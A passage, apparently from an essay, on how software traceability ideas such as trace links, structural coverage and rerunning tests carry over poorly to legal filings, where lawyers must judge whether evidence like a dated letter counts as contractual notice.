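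| What stays unproved | Whether staff will follow it on a busy ward | Whether the judge will accept the argument |

The trace links prove less here than in software. Suppose the filing includes the claim that the client gave notice of the unpaid bill on 4 March, with a link to a letter. A tool can confirm that the letter exists and has that date, but a lawyer has to decide whether it counts as notice under the contract.

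Structural coverage has no good equivalent either, because no tool can measure how much of a filing its reviewers have tested. Reviewers can check the filing against the court's rules to catch omissions like the one in the Purolea case.

Changes also take more effort to check than they do in software. A software team can rerun a thousand tests overnight, but if the lawyer decides to rely on a different clause, somebody has to reread every paragraph that depends on the old one. The trace links show which paragraphs those are, which may be their greatest benefit in this kind of work.
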